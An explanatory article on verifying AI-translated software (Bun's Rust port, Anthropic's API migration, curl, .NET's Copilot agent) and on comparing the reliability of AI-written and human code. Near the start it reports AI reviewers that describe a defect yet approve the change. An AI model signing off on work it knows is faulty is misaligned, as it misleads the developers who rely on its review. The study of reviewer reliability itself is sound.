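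In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the reviewer described the defect and approved the change anyway. Reviewers may also have noticed the problem with Bun's filename limit and approved it, since a comment right beside the number marked it as a placeholder.

These results probably understate how well AI reviewers would judge translations. Another model judged that the original bug report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong changes. Opus accepted one of those six at medium or high effort. In a translation, the old program defines what the new one should do, so a reviewer has less reason to excuse a difference. However, none of these experiments tested translations or the model that Bun used.

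Other recent studies also found AI reviewers unreliable. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models each judge 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The models differed mostly in how readily they rejected code, and none was good at distinguishing correct code from wrong code.

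*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine review systems on 174 real pull requests from Python projects. Each pull request had introduced a known bug and been merged, so the project's own reviewers had missed the bug. The best system found about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by its comments would overestimate how many bugs it catches.

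Repeating a review catches fewer faults than the same number of independent reviews would. Dong tested this on short Python functions that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One review by a model from a different company than the model that wrote the code caught 10.7% of the faulty functions. Eight reviews caught 30.0%, but they also wrongly flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. Eight independent reviews with the same success rate would have caught about 60% of the faulty functions.

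Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 of its high-effort reviews, and every verdict matched the original. In this small sample, adding a second Opus reviewer would not have changed any verdict.

### How far the errors overlap

The published counts are enough to estimate *r* for pairs of reviewers. Of the 55 wrong Django changes, Opus at medium effort failed to reject 26, and Haiku, the smallest of the three models, failed to reject 28 at high effort. Both failed to reject the same 21 changes, compared with about 13 expected if their errors were independent. This gives an *r* of about 0.57 for these two models, which belong to the same family.

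In Song's experiment, Claude missed 94 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. They missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.31.

Two studies measured correlations outside programming. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product labels for online shops. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The last column below shows the formula's result for each correlation, assuming every reviewer misses 30% of faults.

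| Models compared | Task | Correlation | Both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus and Claude Haiku (Shen and colleagues) | Django changes | 0.57 | 21.0% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | Product labels | 0.53 | 20.1% |
| Nine models, seven families (Kohli) | Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 17.2% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | Product labels | 0.34 | 16.1% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 (Song) | Planted errors | 0.31 | 15.5% |

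If the two reviewers' errors were independent, both would miss 9%. Choosing the second reviewer from another family helps, but on these figures it closes less than half of the gap. The tasks differ and some samples are small, so the exact values don't mean much.

The gap may not shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer or are more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors persisted across model families and prompt styles.

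Correlated errors limit the benefit of adding reviewers. When *k* judges vote and their errors have an average correlation *r*, they are worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. For Kohli's nine models this comes to 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. Either of Bun's reviewers could report a fault without a vote, so the formula for two reviewers fits them better.

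A second opinion still helps when errors are correlated, but it helps less. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had five programs vote on each of 224 problems. Voting achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought when the programs came from different models, and 24% when they came from one model.

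### Choosing a different reviewer

Song found that one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two by Claude caught 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song also warns that nobody can check the records of Claude's reviews against its raw output.

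Reviewer models from other companies raise false alarms of their own. In Song's data, GPT-5.4 and Gemini sometimes reported that a tool or feature didn't exist, when it was probably just missing from their training data.

The reviewer's ability matters at least as much as whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5's drafts passed 71.6% of the time. Its own review raised this to 84.5%, and Claude's review raised it to 89.7%. But GPT-5.5's review lowered the pass rate of Claude's drafts from 91.4% to 82.8%.

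In Dong's study, Claude had written the Python functions, and a stronger Claude model blocked far fewer of the faulty ones than the outside reviewer did. However, the Claude reviewer raised at least a minor concern about 59% of the faulty functions, compared with 35% for the outside reviewer. It also raised more concerns about correct functions. The comparison is rough because the two models had different settings, but part of the apparent blind spot may be a higher threshold for blocking code, which better instructions could lower.

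### Counterexamples and planted faults

A reviewer's opinion matters less if the reviewer has to supply an executable counterexample, an input on which the old and new programs behave differently. For Bun's crash on text of odd length, this could be a file with the two-byte marker and one more byte. Anyone can run both versions on it and see that the Zig version returns a string and the Rust version crashes. Two models that share a false belief about a Rust library can still find the bug if one of them tries the input.

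This would also remove many false alarms. Of the 232 rejections in Shen and colleagues' experiment, 216 already included a concrete demonstration, but 27 of the rejected changes were correct. In 18 of those 27 cases, the reviewer had found a real defect that Django's official fix also has. With a translation, running the original and translated programs would show the same defect in both, so it isn't a translation error.

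*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues more generally that AI review is unreliable without something deterministic to check against, such as an executable specification. In a translation, the old program can serve as that specification because it still runs. Bun's team had a working Zig version throughout and could have required reviewers to provide counterexamples as soon as the Rust version could run. For a memory-safety fault, the counterexample can be a few lines of safe Rust that make Miri report an error, like those in the `PathString` bug report. Faults that depend on thread timing are harder to demonstrate, so reviewers should still be able to report them without a counterexample.

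Counterexamples don't show how many faults the reviewers missed. To measure that, a team can plant known faults in a copy of the code and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose it plants 100 faults, each of two reviewers misses 30, and 20 of the faults are missed by both. Then *m* is 0.3, and solving the formula for *r* gives (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.52. With only 100 faults, the true miss rate could be from about 22% to 40%. Even so, the team would know much more about its reviewers than anyone knows about Bun's.

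The planted faults have to resemble real ones. Bun's team could undo its fixes for the 19 regressions, one at a time, and give the faulty versions to new reviewers. These faults are harder to find than average because reviewers have already missed them once, so the test would overstate the miss rate for ordinary mistakes, but it would be fair for the kind of mistake that reaches users.

A newer model might have memorized the fixes, though, since they are public. Shen and colleagues asked Opus to write Django's official fixes from the bug reports alone, and it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the reports didn't contain. But its reviews that drew on memorized fixes accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% for its other reviews. Newly written faults avoid this problem, and they take little effort to produce because a model can write them, preferably one from a different family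 than the reviewers.

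## Checks in production and maintenance after release

Tests, proofs and reviews happen before anyone depends on the new program. Once people use it, it receives requests and runs in conditions that nobody thought to test. A team can limit the damage by keeping the old version running and comparing the two on real requests, or by giving the new version to a few users before everyone else.

### Comparing both versions on live requests

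A web service can answer its users with the old version while the new one processes copies of the same requests. In outline, such a shadow comparison looks like this:

```python
def handle(request):
    answer = old(request)
    run_later(check, request, answer)
    return answer                  # users only see the old version's answer

def check(request, answer):
    if clean(new(request)) != clean(answer):
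        report(request)
```

The function `clean` removes details that may legitimately differ, such as timestamps, but if it removes too much, it hides real faults. The new version also mustn't change anything outside itself, because if both versions charge a credit card, the customer pays twice. The team has to disconnect the new version from payment systems and databases, so the comparison can't check those connections.

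Unlike test cases, real requests are a fair sample of what users do. The 3/*n* limit for clean runs therefore applies to requests that arrive after the last repair, at least until users change their habits.

Anthropic relied on this kind of comparison when it moved its Messages API from Python to Rust. Customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps use this API to reach Claude, and its traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the core request path in about a week. Checking it was harder, because users of a live system rely on quirks that no test covers. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026), the testing and human review took months. Anthropic announced on 25 November that the migration was finished, and says it cut processor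 time per request by about 70%.

*Same reply, different turn* (Foma, 2026) repeats two figures from Anthropic's account. In April the port passed about 98% of its tests, but only about a quarter of the inputs that Anthropic compared on production traffic matched. One wrong default value could affect most requests, so the low match rate doesn't mean that three quarters of the code was wrong. But anyone who relied on the test results would have greatly overestimated how close the port was to finished.

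Language models make such a comparison harder because they can produce different output from the same input. Anthropic therefore ran the model once and replayed its output to the Rust version, so that any remaining difference came from the code. Teams of Claude agents then tracked down and fixed the differences.

Replaying a recording can hide faults. Foma made up a model reply that asks a program to call a weather function, cut off the end, and sent the shortened reply twice. When the header gave the shortened length, the receiving program treated the reply as complete and called the function. When the header gave the original length, the program reported a broken connection and never called the function. A replay that recalculates the length would therefore make an interrupted reply look complete. In another trial, Foma's own code gave each of two cities the other's forecast, and the mistake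 appeared only in the program's next request. These small experiments don't show that Anthropic's replay had either problem, but they suggest comparing what a program does next as well as what it received.

Like any comparison with the old program, this one misses bugs that both versions share. It also misses faults that appear only on inputs nobody has sent yet.

### Releasing to a few users, with a way back

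A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their crash and error rates with everyone else's. It exercises the whole system, including the connections that a shadow comparison has to cut. However, ordinary crashes can hide new ones. Suppose a share *c* of sessions crash anyway, and *n* sessions use the new version. The number of crashes varies by chance by about √(*cn*), so an additional crash rate *q* stands out only if

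- *q* > 2√(*c*/*n*), roughly

If one session in 1,000 already crashes and 100,000 sessions use the new version, a new fault has to crash about one session in 5,000 before the team can detect it from the crash rate. Detecting a fault ten times as rare would take ten million sessions. A shadow comparison of 100,000 requests would show a fault that affects one request in 50,000 about twice, because it checks each result against a correct answer. It can also find wrong answers that don't cause a crash, which the crash rate misses. Crash reports that identify the failing code make rare crashes easier to detect.

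LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to AI models, uses a cautious form of staged release in which operators can switch on a Rust core for one model at a time. Each answer from that core carries a label, and if the Rust code hits any error, the gateway falls back to Python. The fallback protects users from crashes but not from silent errors, which were far more common in Hassnain's study.

Some changes can't be undone by restoring the old code. A new version may have sent messages, or saved data that the old version can't read. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) adds that configuration, data and automation triggered the worst outages of the past year, although the underlying defects were in code. A translated program could likewise pass a careful release and fail months later when someone changes a setting. More changes now depend on checks after release. paddo cites Faros AI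 data on 22,000 developers, in which the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

### Bun from the merge to version 1.4

Bun runs on its users' own computers, so its developers had no central stream of requests to copy. They had to release the port in stages and wait for reports.

According to devtake, Jarred Sumner still saw a very high chance on 9 May that he would throw away the Rust version of Bun, but he merged it five days later. A commit on 17 May changed the version number to 1.4.0. In July, Willison found that number inside Claude Code, when the only public builds of Bun 1.4.0 were previews. Willison concluded that the Rust version was already running on millions of devices and that hardly anyone seemed to have noticed.

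That is good evidence for the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses. But Claude Code runs in a terminal, so it probably makes little use of Bun's web server, database drivers or bundler. Claude Code's users were also testing a version that Bun's own users could get only by requesting a preview.

Prisma tested other parts when it put the preview into production. On the last stable Zig version, a script that used S3, Amazon's storage service, exceeded 900 MB of memory after about 96 rounds. In a longer run, its memory use grew until the system killed it. On the Rust version, the same script ran for 4,096 rounds and peaked at about 118 MB. In older versions, the pool of database connections also consistently froze when Prisma woke a server that had shut down while idle. The Rust version recovered in Prisma's tests. Few test suites put a server to sleep and wake it, so this kind of fault first shows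 up in production.

It is often unclear whether such a fault came from the port. For the week of the merge, *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) lists a fix to `fetch`, the function that sends web requests. After losing a connection, `fetch` could repeat a request that isn't safe to send twice, such as an order. The agents may have introduced this fault or copied it from the original Zig code.

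### Port errors and deliberate changes

Version 1.4 made this harder to judge because it combined the port with many other changes. Jarred and colleagues announced more than 2,900 fixed issues, but that count starts from version 1.3.0, which came out before the port began. They attribute the fall in Claude Code's median processor use, from 5.8% to 2.5%, to changes in memory allocation and garbage collection rather than to Rust.

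Some programs stopped working after the upgrade. For エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer moved a small server and a file-processing script to the new version and ran the same code on both. Four things broke:

| Feature | Bun 1.3.14 | Bun 1.4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| `res.writeHeader()` in a web server | Worked | Stops with an error because the function no longer exists |
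| `read()` on a paused data stream | Returned all the waiting data | Returns one piece at a time |
| `CString`, for text from C libraries | Kept the text's memory address | Is an ordinary string without the address |
| Text without quotation marks in `bunfig.toml` | Accepted | Bun refuses to start |

These changes all look deliberate, not like translation errors. Bun dropped `writeHeader()` to match version 26 of Node.js, the older runtime that Bun is meant to replace, and it now reads configuration files strictly. But intent makes little difference to someone whose program breaks, and the change to `read()` is worse than most of Bun's known port errors because a program that calls it only once silently loses the rest of its data.

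Developers can usually find the cause by running the failing program on the last version in the old language, the first build in the new one and the current release. If the first Rust build already behaves differently from the last Zig version, the port is the likely cause. If the difference appears only in a later build, the likely cause is a change made to the Rust code after the port. This works best when the first build contains only the translation, which is a good reason to release a port before adding features to it. Bun's early previews were nearly pure translations, but they already contained some fixes.

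### Missed dates and 5,000 pull requests

Sumner announced on 24 June that Bun 1.4 would ship on 7 July. Piirainen lists the later promises, up to 17 August, when Sumner admitted in a post that nobody would believe another date but suggested 18 August. The release came on 20 August, six weeks after the first promised date. By Piirainen's count, the gap between stable releases was already the longest since 2022.

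Piirainen accepts that software is often late and objects more to the repeated promises. The delay may have helped, because it gave Claude Code and Prisma more time to find faults before other users got the new version.

The 5,000 open pull requests are harder to dismiss. According to Piirainen, GitHub recommends fewer than 1,000 against one branch, and React, a widely used web library, has 441. In the month before the article, Bun's main agent account made about 15,800 commits and Sumner made 790. The whole port took fewer than 7,000. It isn't clear how many of the agents' commits reached the main codebase. Many of the open pull requests may be duplicates or out of date, but someone still has to find the important fixes among them.

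Sumner doesn't seem to have answered this criticism at length. In a post that Piirainen quotes, Sumner says most of Bun's pull requests come from "Claude prompting Claude", and apparently means this as a sign of progress. The backlog hasn't stopped releases. Version 1.4.3 came out seven weeks after 1.4, and Sumner counts 166 fixed issues in it.

### Two Rust versions of curl

Daniel Stenberg responded to the two AI-made versions of curl by saying that writing code once had never been the difficult part of software. The second version reportedly cost $8,600, or less than five cents for each of curl's 185,000 lines of C. The agents turned these into 340,000 lines of Rust in just over three weeks. Besides the tests, Stenberg credits curl's extensive documentation and the years of curl code that AI models had trained on.

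In the same three weeks, curl's developers merged more than 300 commits, including over 200 bug fixes and fixes for a few vulnerabilities. Neither Rust version had any of these fixes. Stenberg expects another 200 fixes every month and asks whether the Rust versions will keep up.

Stenberg concedes that agents could translate new commits as they appear. curl averages about 11 commits a day. If each changes 30 lines, which is a guess, translating them at the original price per line would cost about $15 a day. Even at ten times that price, the model would cost less than the people needed to decide whether each fix applies to Rust code with a different structure, test it and answer users when it goes wrong.

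Stenberg also doubts that Rust would have helped curl much. Of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl by mid-November 2026, a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14, or 17%. That is far below Wallach's figure of 70% for programs such as Chrome and Windows, although a count doesn't measure how serious each flaw is. One commenter replied that 17% was a very good reason to switch.

Falling behind on security fixes can cancel out that benefit. The other 67 vulnerabilities average about three every two weeks. If they were already in the C code that the agents translated, a Rust copy that is four weeks behind would have about six publicly known vulnerabilities at any time. An attacker could read curl's announcements and try each one on the copy. Today, the original is the safer choice unless the copy's developers can show that they apply curl's security fixes within days.

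### When maintainers port their own program

Stenberg's argument is strongest against copies made by outsiders. When maintainers replace their own program, its users, bug reports and developers all move to the new version, so the new version has no separate original to keep up with. Bun's port is the clearest example.

Other projects have done the same with critical code. The web host NearlyFreeSpeech replaced the C++ servers that route and encrypt traffic for its customers' sites. Its account, *How (and why) we rewrote our production C++ frontend infrastructure in Rust* (2026), says that proposals for such rewrites should often be rejected. The Meta Tech Podcast (2025) interviewed two engineers who were replacing, piece by piece, a messaging library that was written in C decades ago and handles billions of messages a day.

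These ports still support Stenberg's main point. The first version of Anthropic's API took a week to write and months to check. Bun's first version took eleven days to write and another fourteen weeks to reach a stable release.

The time spent checking matters because the old program keeps changing. Until the new one takes over, a team has to make every change twice or stop adding features. According to Anthropic's guide to large migrations, this used to last for quarters or years and could end with a new version that did only 90% of what the old one did. Anthropic says the worst case now is deleting the branch and trying again. That is true while the new code is still on a branch, but not once users have adapted to the new version and the old one has gone months without fixes.

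Maintainers of a translation may also have to keep up with changes to the original program. Bun 1.4.3 added a type checker ported from typescript-go, which Microsoft continues to develop. Sumner promises to keep up with new versions of TypeScript and runs its complete conformance suite on every commit. The port passes all 51,210 tests, but Sumner didn't consider that enough for such a complex program. The team, which had just learned what a test suite can miss, also deliberately misconfigured 72 popular projects and compared the errors from both checkers, which had to agree on file, line, column and error code. This is a better check than most translations get.

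### ast-grep's narrower Tree-sitter

The developer of ast-grep, a tool that searches code by its structure, tried to make something between a copy and a replacement of Tree-sitter, the C library ast-grep depends on to turn source code into a tree. The developer had wanted to rewrite the library for years but found it too much work for one person until ChatGPT could write the Rust code.

In the first version, the developer aimed only to match the C library's behaviour, using the existing tests as the standard. The developer then tried to make the parser faster. One attempt produced fast but unreadable code. Only measurements of the whole tool showed that even a faster parser could make ast-grep slower, because the program also has to read each tree and free its memory.

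In the final version, parsing is about 30% faster, and ast-grep uses 22% less processor time on its usual work while producing exactly the same outline of a codebase, but it needs about 30% more memory. These are the developer's own benchmarks, but the source code is public.

The Rust version can't replace Tree-sitter for everyone. It can't update a tree after a small edit, which code editors need, and it can't load languages compiled to WebAssembly. It also still has many unsafe blocks. Removing the two features is sensible for ast-grep, because the tool reads complete files and its developer has less code to maintain. But Tree-sitter's developers won't maintain this version, so ast-grep's developer has to decide which of their future fixes to carry over.

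### Who repairs the translated code

Far fewer programmers know Rust well than know C or Python, so a translation into Rust can leave a team running a program it can't repair. The two Meta engineers weren't Rust experts when they began, but learned the language as they replaced the old code. When agents do the whole port in eleven days, the team's programmers get the code before they have had time to learn Rust.

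Matsakis (2026) argues in *RIIIR* that AI removes much of this difficulty, because an assistant can explain unfamiliar code and Rust's compiler catches many of the assistant's mistakes. Matsakis has helped design Rust for many years and has an interest in its adoption, but the argument is plausible for ordinary safe code. It is weaker for a mechanical translation, which contains many unsafe blocks, because a team new to Rust must then work with the part of the language that demands the most expertise.

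Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, goes further and argues from Bun's example that programming languages have become interchangeable (quoted in Willison, 2026). He says Bun could move to almost any other language within a week or two, and that even Rust is "expendable". If he is right, a shortage of Rust programmers would hardly matter, because a team could translate its program into a language it knows.

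Bun's history gives this some support. Sumner writes on Bun's website that the project began in 2021 as a line-for-line port of a Go program to Zig, so it has now changed languages twice. But Hashimoto's figure of a week or two covers only writing the code. A team that leaves Rust would again need months to check the result, and would have fewer people who remember why the code works as it does.

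## Whether AI-written code is more or less reliable than human-written code

By July 2026, Bun's Rust version had fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig release and introduced 19 known regressions. These counts are not clear evidence that AI-written code is more reliable, because the port changed the language as well as the author, and nobody knows how many bugs remain. Larger studies from 2025 and 2026 compare AI and human code more directly, but their results conflict, partly because they measure different things.

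### Four measures of reliability

People who call one author's code more reliable usually rely on one of these measures:

- defects per line or per function
- vulnerabilities per line or per function
- the share of proposed changes that maintainers accept
- the share of accepted changes that someone later reverts or fixes

Even for the same code, the choice of measure can reverse the result. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that AI models wrote from the same descriptions. They counted warnings from static analysers, which are programs that search code for suspicious patterns without running it. For C, their totals give roughly these rates for people and for OpenAI's model gpt-oss:

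| Warnings in C code | People, per 1,000 functions | gpt-oss, per 1,000 functions | People, per 1,000 lines | gpt-oss, per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 801 | 680 | 30 | 47 |
| Security | 207 | 172 | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| Severe security | 48 | 21 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

gpt-oss does better per function in every row but worse per line in the first two, because its functions are shorter, averaging 14.5 lines compared with 26.4.

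Counting defects per function is fairer if the AI and human versions do the same job. Improta and colleagues suspect the two versions often don't, and that the models leave out error handling and unusual cases. They didn't test whether any of the functions worked, so a tidy function that returns the wrong answer counts as free of defects.

The measures based on maintainers' decisions have gaps too. Maintainers may reject correct code they don't want. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it.

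### What distorts the comparisons

The biggest problem with comparing agents and people is probably that they may do different tasks. Suppose they are equally good, and both break something in 1% of easy changes and 5% of hard ones. If 90% of the agents' changes are easy but only half of the people's are, agents break something in 1.4% of their changes and people in 3%, so agents look about twice as reliable. Developers seem to be more careful about using AI when the stakes are high. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 62% of commits with AI code came in the 30 days before a release, compared with 69% of human commits.

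Reviewers also treat the two groups differently. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests from agents and found no visible feedback or corrections by reviewers in 288 of them (79%). Reviewers clearly gave feedback or made corrections on only one of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex, compared with 29 of the 49 from GitHub's Copilot. Heavier review catches more mistakes and adds human work, which makes an agent look better.

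The age of the code also affects the comparison. Human code in an established project has usually been in use for years, during which people have fixed many of its mistakes, so comparing it with new AI code favors the human code. Counting reported bugs can bias the comparison the other way, because users have had longer to find bugs in the older code.

It is also hard to tell which code was written by AI. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of AI agents. In data up to autumn 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. A search for its account name alone would have found 28,154 of them. A study that relied on the account name could count the other 97% as human-written, which would make AI and human code look more alike than they are.

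Even if a commit is correctly labelled as AI-written, the label doesn't show which problems were already in the file. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) therefore runs its analysers on the code just before and just after each AI commit, to avoid attributing older problems to the AI.

A translation changes the author and the language at once, so comparing Bun's old Zig code with its new Rust code can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require another version, such as a Rust port written by people, and nobody is likely to pay for one just for the comparison.

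### 878 changes to .NET

.NET is Microsoft's platform for running programs written in C# and related languages. Its core repository, dotnet/runtime, has about 14 million lines of code, and the team began using GitHub's cloud agent there on 19 May 2025. Toub, the engineer who also ported the Copilot runtime to Rust, describes the results up to 22 March 2026 in an account published by Microsoft.

| Who opened the pull request | Total | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open | Success rate |
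|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff | 3,082 | 2,556 | 377 | 149 | 87.1% |
| Outside contributors | 1,411 | 1,029 | 262 | 120 | 79.7% |
| The Copilot agent | 878 | 535 | 253 | 90 | 67.9% |
| Other bots, such as those that update dependencies | 810 | 666 | 109 | 35 | 85.9% |

The success rate leaves out pull requests that are still open. Maintainers later reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%) and 33 of the other 4,251 (0.8%). With only three reverts, the agent's true rate could be between about 0.1% and 1.6%, so it could be twice as high as everyone else's or much lower.

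Toub warns against using the success rates to rank the agent against human developers. The agent can't open pull requests on its own, so a maintainer chose each of its tasks. Maintainers mostly gave it limited, well-described tasks and kept those that were complex and needed judgement. They were especially cautious about the C++ parts of .NET. The agent's success rate was 85% for removing old code and 55% for improving performance, so a different mix of tasks would have given a different overall rate.

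Preparation mattered too. At first, the agent couldn't download the packages it needed to build .NET, so it submitted code it had never compiled. Its success rate was 38% before the team began to fix the setup and 69% afterwards. Toub credits the preparation for the increase, although newer models also helped over the ten months.

A closed pull request isn't always a failure. In one case, someone filed a bug report asking for .NET to reject certain odd search patterns. The agent made the change correctly but had to alter existing tests, and Toub realised from those tests that the old behaviour was deliberate. He closed both the pull request and the bug report. In another 56 closed pull requests, the agent had changed no lines, often because the developer had changed their mind or the problem was already fixed. Excluding those 56, the agent's success rate is 73%.

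The agent also did not produce all of the merged code alone. People added their own commits to 52% of its merged pull requests, while only 10% of merged human pull requests had commits from a second person. Reviewers also left more comments on the agent's changes, a median of 10 compared with 7. The low revert rate therefore reflects the reviewers' work as well as the agent's.

The type of code probably helped as well. Two thirds of the lines in the agent's merged changes were tests, compared with half in a sample of human ones. A bad test can't crash a user's program, so maintainers have less reason to revert it. But it can do damage later if it treats an existing bug as the correct behaviour, as some of the agent's tests did.

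Toub says that most of the team's pull requests now involve significant help from AI, so the human group isn't purely human either. The .NET figures therefore compare an agent that works mostly alone before review with experts who use AI as they work. They suggest that an agent's changes can last as well as people's if experts choose the tasks and correct the results.

The gap in acceptance is smaller across open-source projects in general. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 76.8% of 31,268 closed pull requests from agents and 82.8% of 6,135 from people.

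### Later fixes and reverts

Developers may still have to do follow-up work when the revert rate is low. In one .NET case, the agent correctly fixed a decoding error that a developer had reported. The developer then found related cases that the agent hadn't looked for and opened another pull request. This doesn't count as a revert because the agent's fix stayed in place.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for bug fixes that followed merged pull requests by five agents and by people. The pull requests all came from popular open-source projects, mostly from the first half of 2025. Each fix had to come within 30 days and edit at least one of the same files. An AI judge then decided whether it repaired a fault in the earlier change. A person rechecked 60 cases in which the judge had said yes and found 54 correct.

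Agents' changes needed a fix 3.7% of the time, compared with 2.3% for human changes. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The overall gap is about one extra fix for every 75 merged changes. Lighter review may explain some of this gap, because careful reviewers can have authors correct mistakes before the merge.

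*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests but looked at reverts within 90 days. The revert rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for the agent Devin. The other three agents, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, didn't differ clearly from people. The choice of agent therefore seems to matter more than whether an agent or a person wrote the change, although users also give different agents different work.

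Kraishan's revert rates are more than ten times .NET's because of how he counts reverts. He takes the file that a pull request changed most and looks for any later commit to that file whose message suggests a revert. That commit may undo a different change, so frequently edited files raise the rate.

The result for Codex has another weakness. Kraishan's human changes come from 810 repositories, which contain only 9,750 pull requests from all the agents combined. His revert rate for Codex is based on 17,756 pull requests, so at least 45% of them come from projects with no human changes in the comparison.

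Other researchers work backwards from bug fixes. The usual method, called SZZ, finds commits whose messages mention a fix and traces the repaired lines to the commit that introduced them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that, by this method, agents' pull requests were less likely than human ones to introduce bugs.

Khosravani and Mockus used a rougher version, examining the last commit to the same file before a fix. Claude Code's share of these commits was only a third of its share of all commits in the project. The two shares would be equal if its commits were as likely as any others to come just before a fix. People also reverted Claude Code's commits less often than human ones, at 1.1% compared with 1.6%.

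These figures probably make the agents look more reliable than they are, because Khosravani and Mockus counted only bug fixes made by humans and so likely missed many of the agents' mistakes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 70% of the pull requests that fixed an agent's change came from the same agent.

The count of follow-up fixes is the most convincing of these results because it includes only fixes confirmed to concern the earlier change and compares agents with people in the same repositories. It suggests that agents in early 2025 left somewhat more mistakes in merged code than people did, but about 96% of the agents' changes needed no such fix in the first month.

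### Warnings in the code itself

Early security research mostly examined AI code without comparing it with human code. Kraishan reports that Pearce and colleagues found about 40% of Copilot's suggestions vulnerable in situations chosen for their security risk, but this didn't show whether people would have done better on the same tasks. Two later experiments with programmers who used AI partly contradicted each other.

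Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, added the human side, with more than 500,000 samples in Python and Java. They found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the AI code. When the same team added C in 2026, the result no longer held for every language. The table gives the share of functions with at least one security warning:

| Language | People | AI models |
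|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 5.7% to 8.0% |
| Java | 3.0% | 6.1% to 19.6% |
| C | 8.9% | 6.7% to 9.4% |

Human-written C code had more warnings about buffer overflows, while model-written C code had more about race conditions, which are faults that depend on the timing of events. This matters for translation because Rust prevents most buffer overflows but not every kind of race. The race warnings in C often concern a file that changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it, which safe Rust also allows.

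The quality warnings are harder to interpret. Almost half of the warnings in human Python code come from one rule against using a class's internal parts from outside, which experienced programmers often break on purpose. A common warning in C flags neighbouring parameters of the same type, because a caller could swap them by accident. The models had to use the human function's parameters, so their code got this warning for a choice a person had made.

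The models in this comparison are also old. For Python and Java, the OpenAI model is GPT-3.5, which powered early versions of ChatGPT. The models wrote each function in one attempt without seeing the rest of the program, whereas an agent can read the project, run its code and correct mistakes.

Mao and colleagues studied AI-written code that developers had kept in real projects. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment referred to. In a manual check, 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files appeared to be AI-generated. They compared this code with human-written code of similar length from the same repository and language, if possible from a nearby folder. All the human-written code predated the project's first known use of AI.

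The analyser CodeQL gave 10.0 warnings per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.6 per 1,000 lines of human code. Severe warnings were equally common in both, at about 0.5 per 1,000 lines. Around half of the warnings concerned unused code or values, which are usually harmless. Without them, the rates are roughly 5.6 for AI code and 6.6 for human code, so the advantage for AI is small.

The AI code also needed more changes in the 90 days after it was committed and took longer to settle. This is consistent with the follow-up fixes in agents' pull requests, and it suggests that analyser warnings poorly predict how much work code will need later.

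Mao and colleagues may have found a more favourable result because they sampled code that developers had chosen, edited and kept, while Improta and colleagues took whatever the model produced. But developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may not be typical, and most of the code in Mao and colleagues' sample also came from older models.

### What newer models change

Improta and colleagues tried a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8 from May 2026, on 600 of their tasks. Its functions were no longer unusually short, and the difference in quality had almost disappeared, with 933 quality warnings for its code and 947 for the human code.

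Opus's code still had at least one security warning in more of the tasks, 30.2% compared with 22.7% for people. Most of the difference was in Python, where severe warnings affected 7.5% of Opus's functions and 1.5% of the human ones. In Java and C, severe warnings were about equally common in Opus's code and human code.

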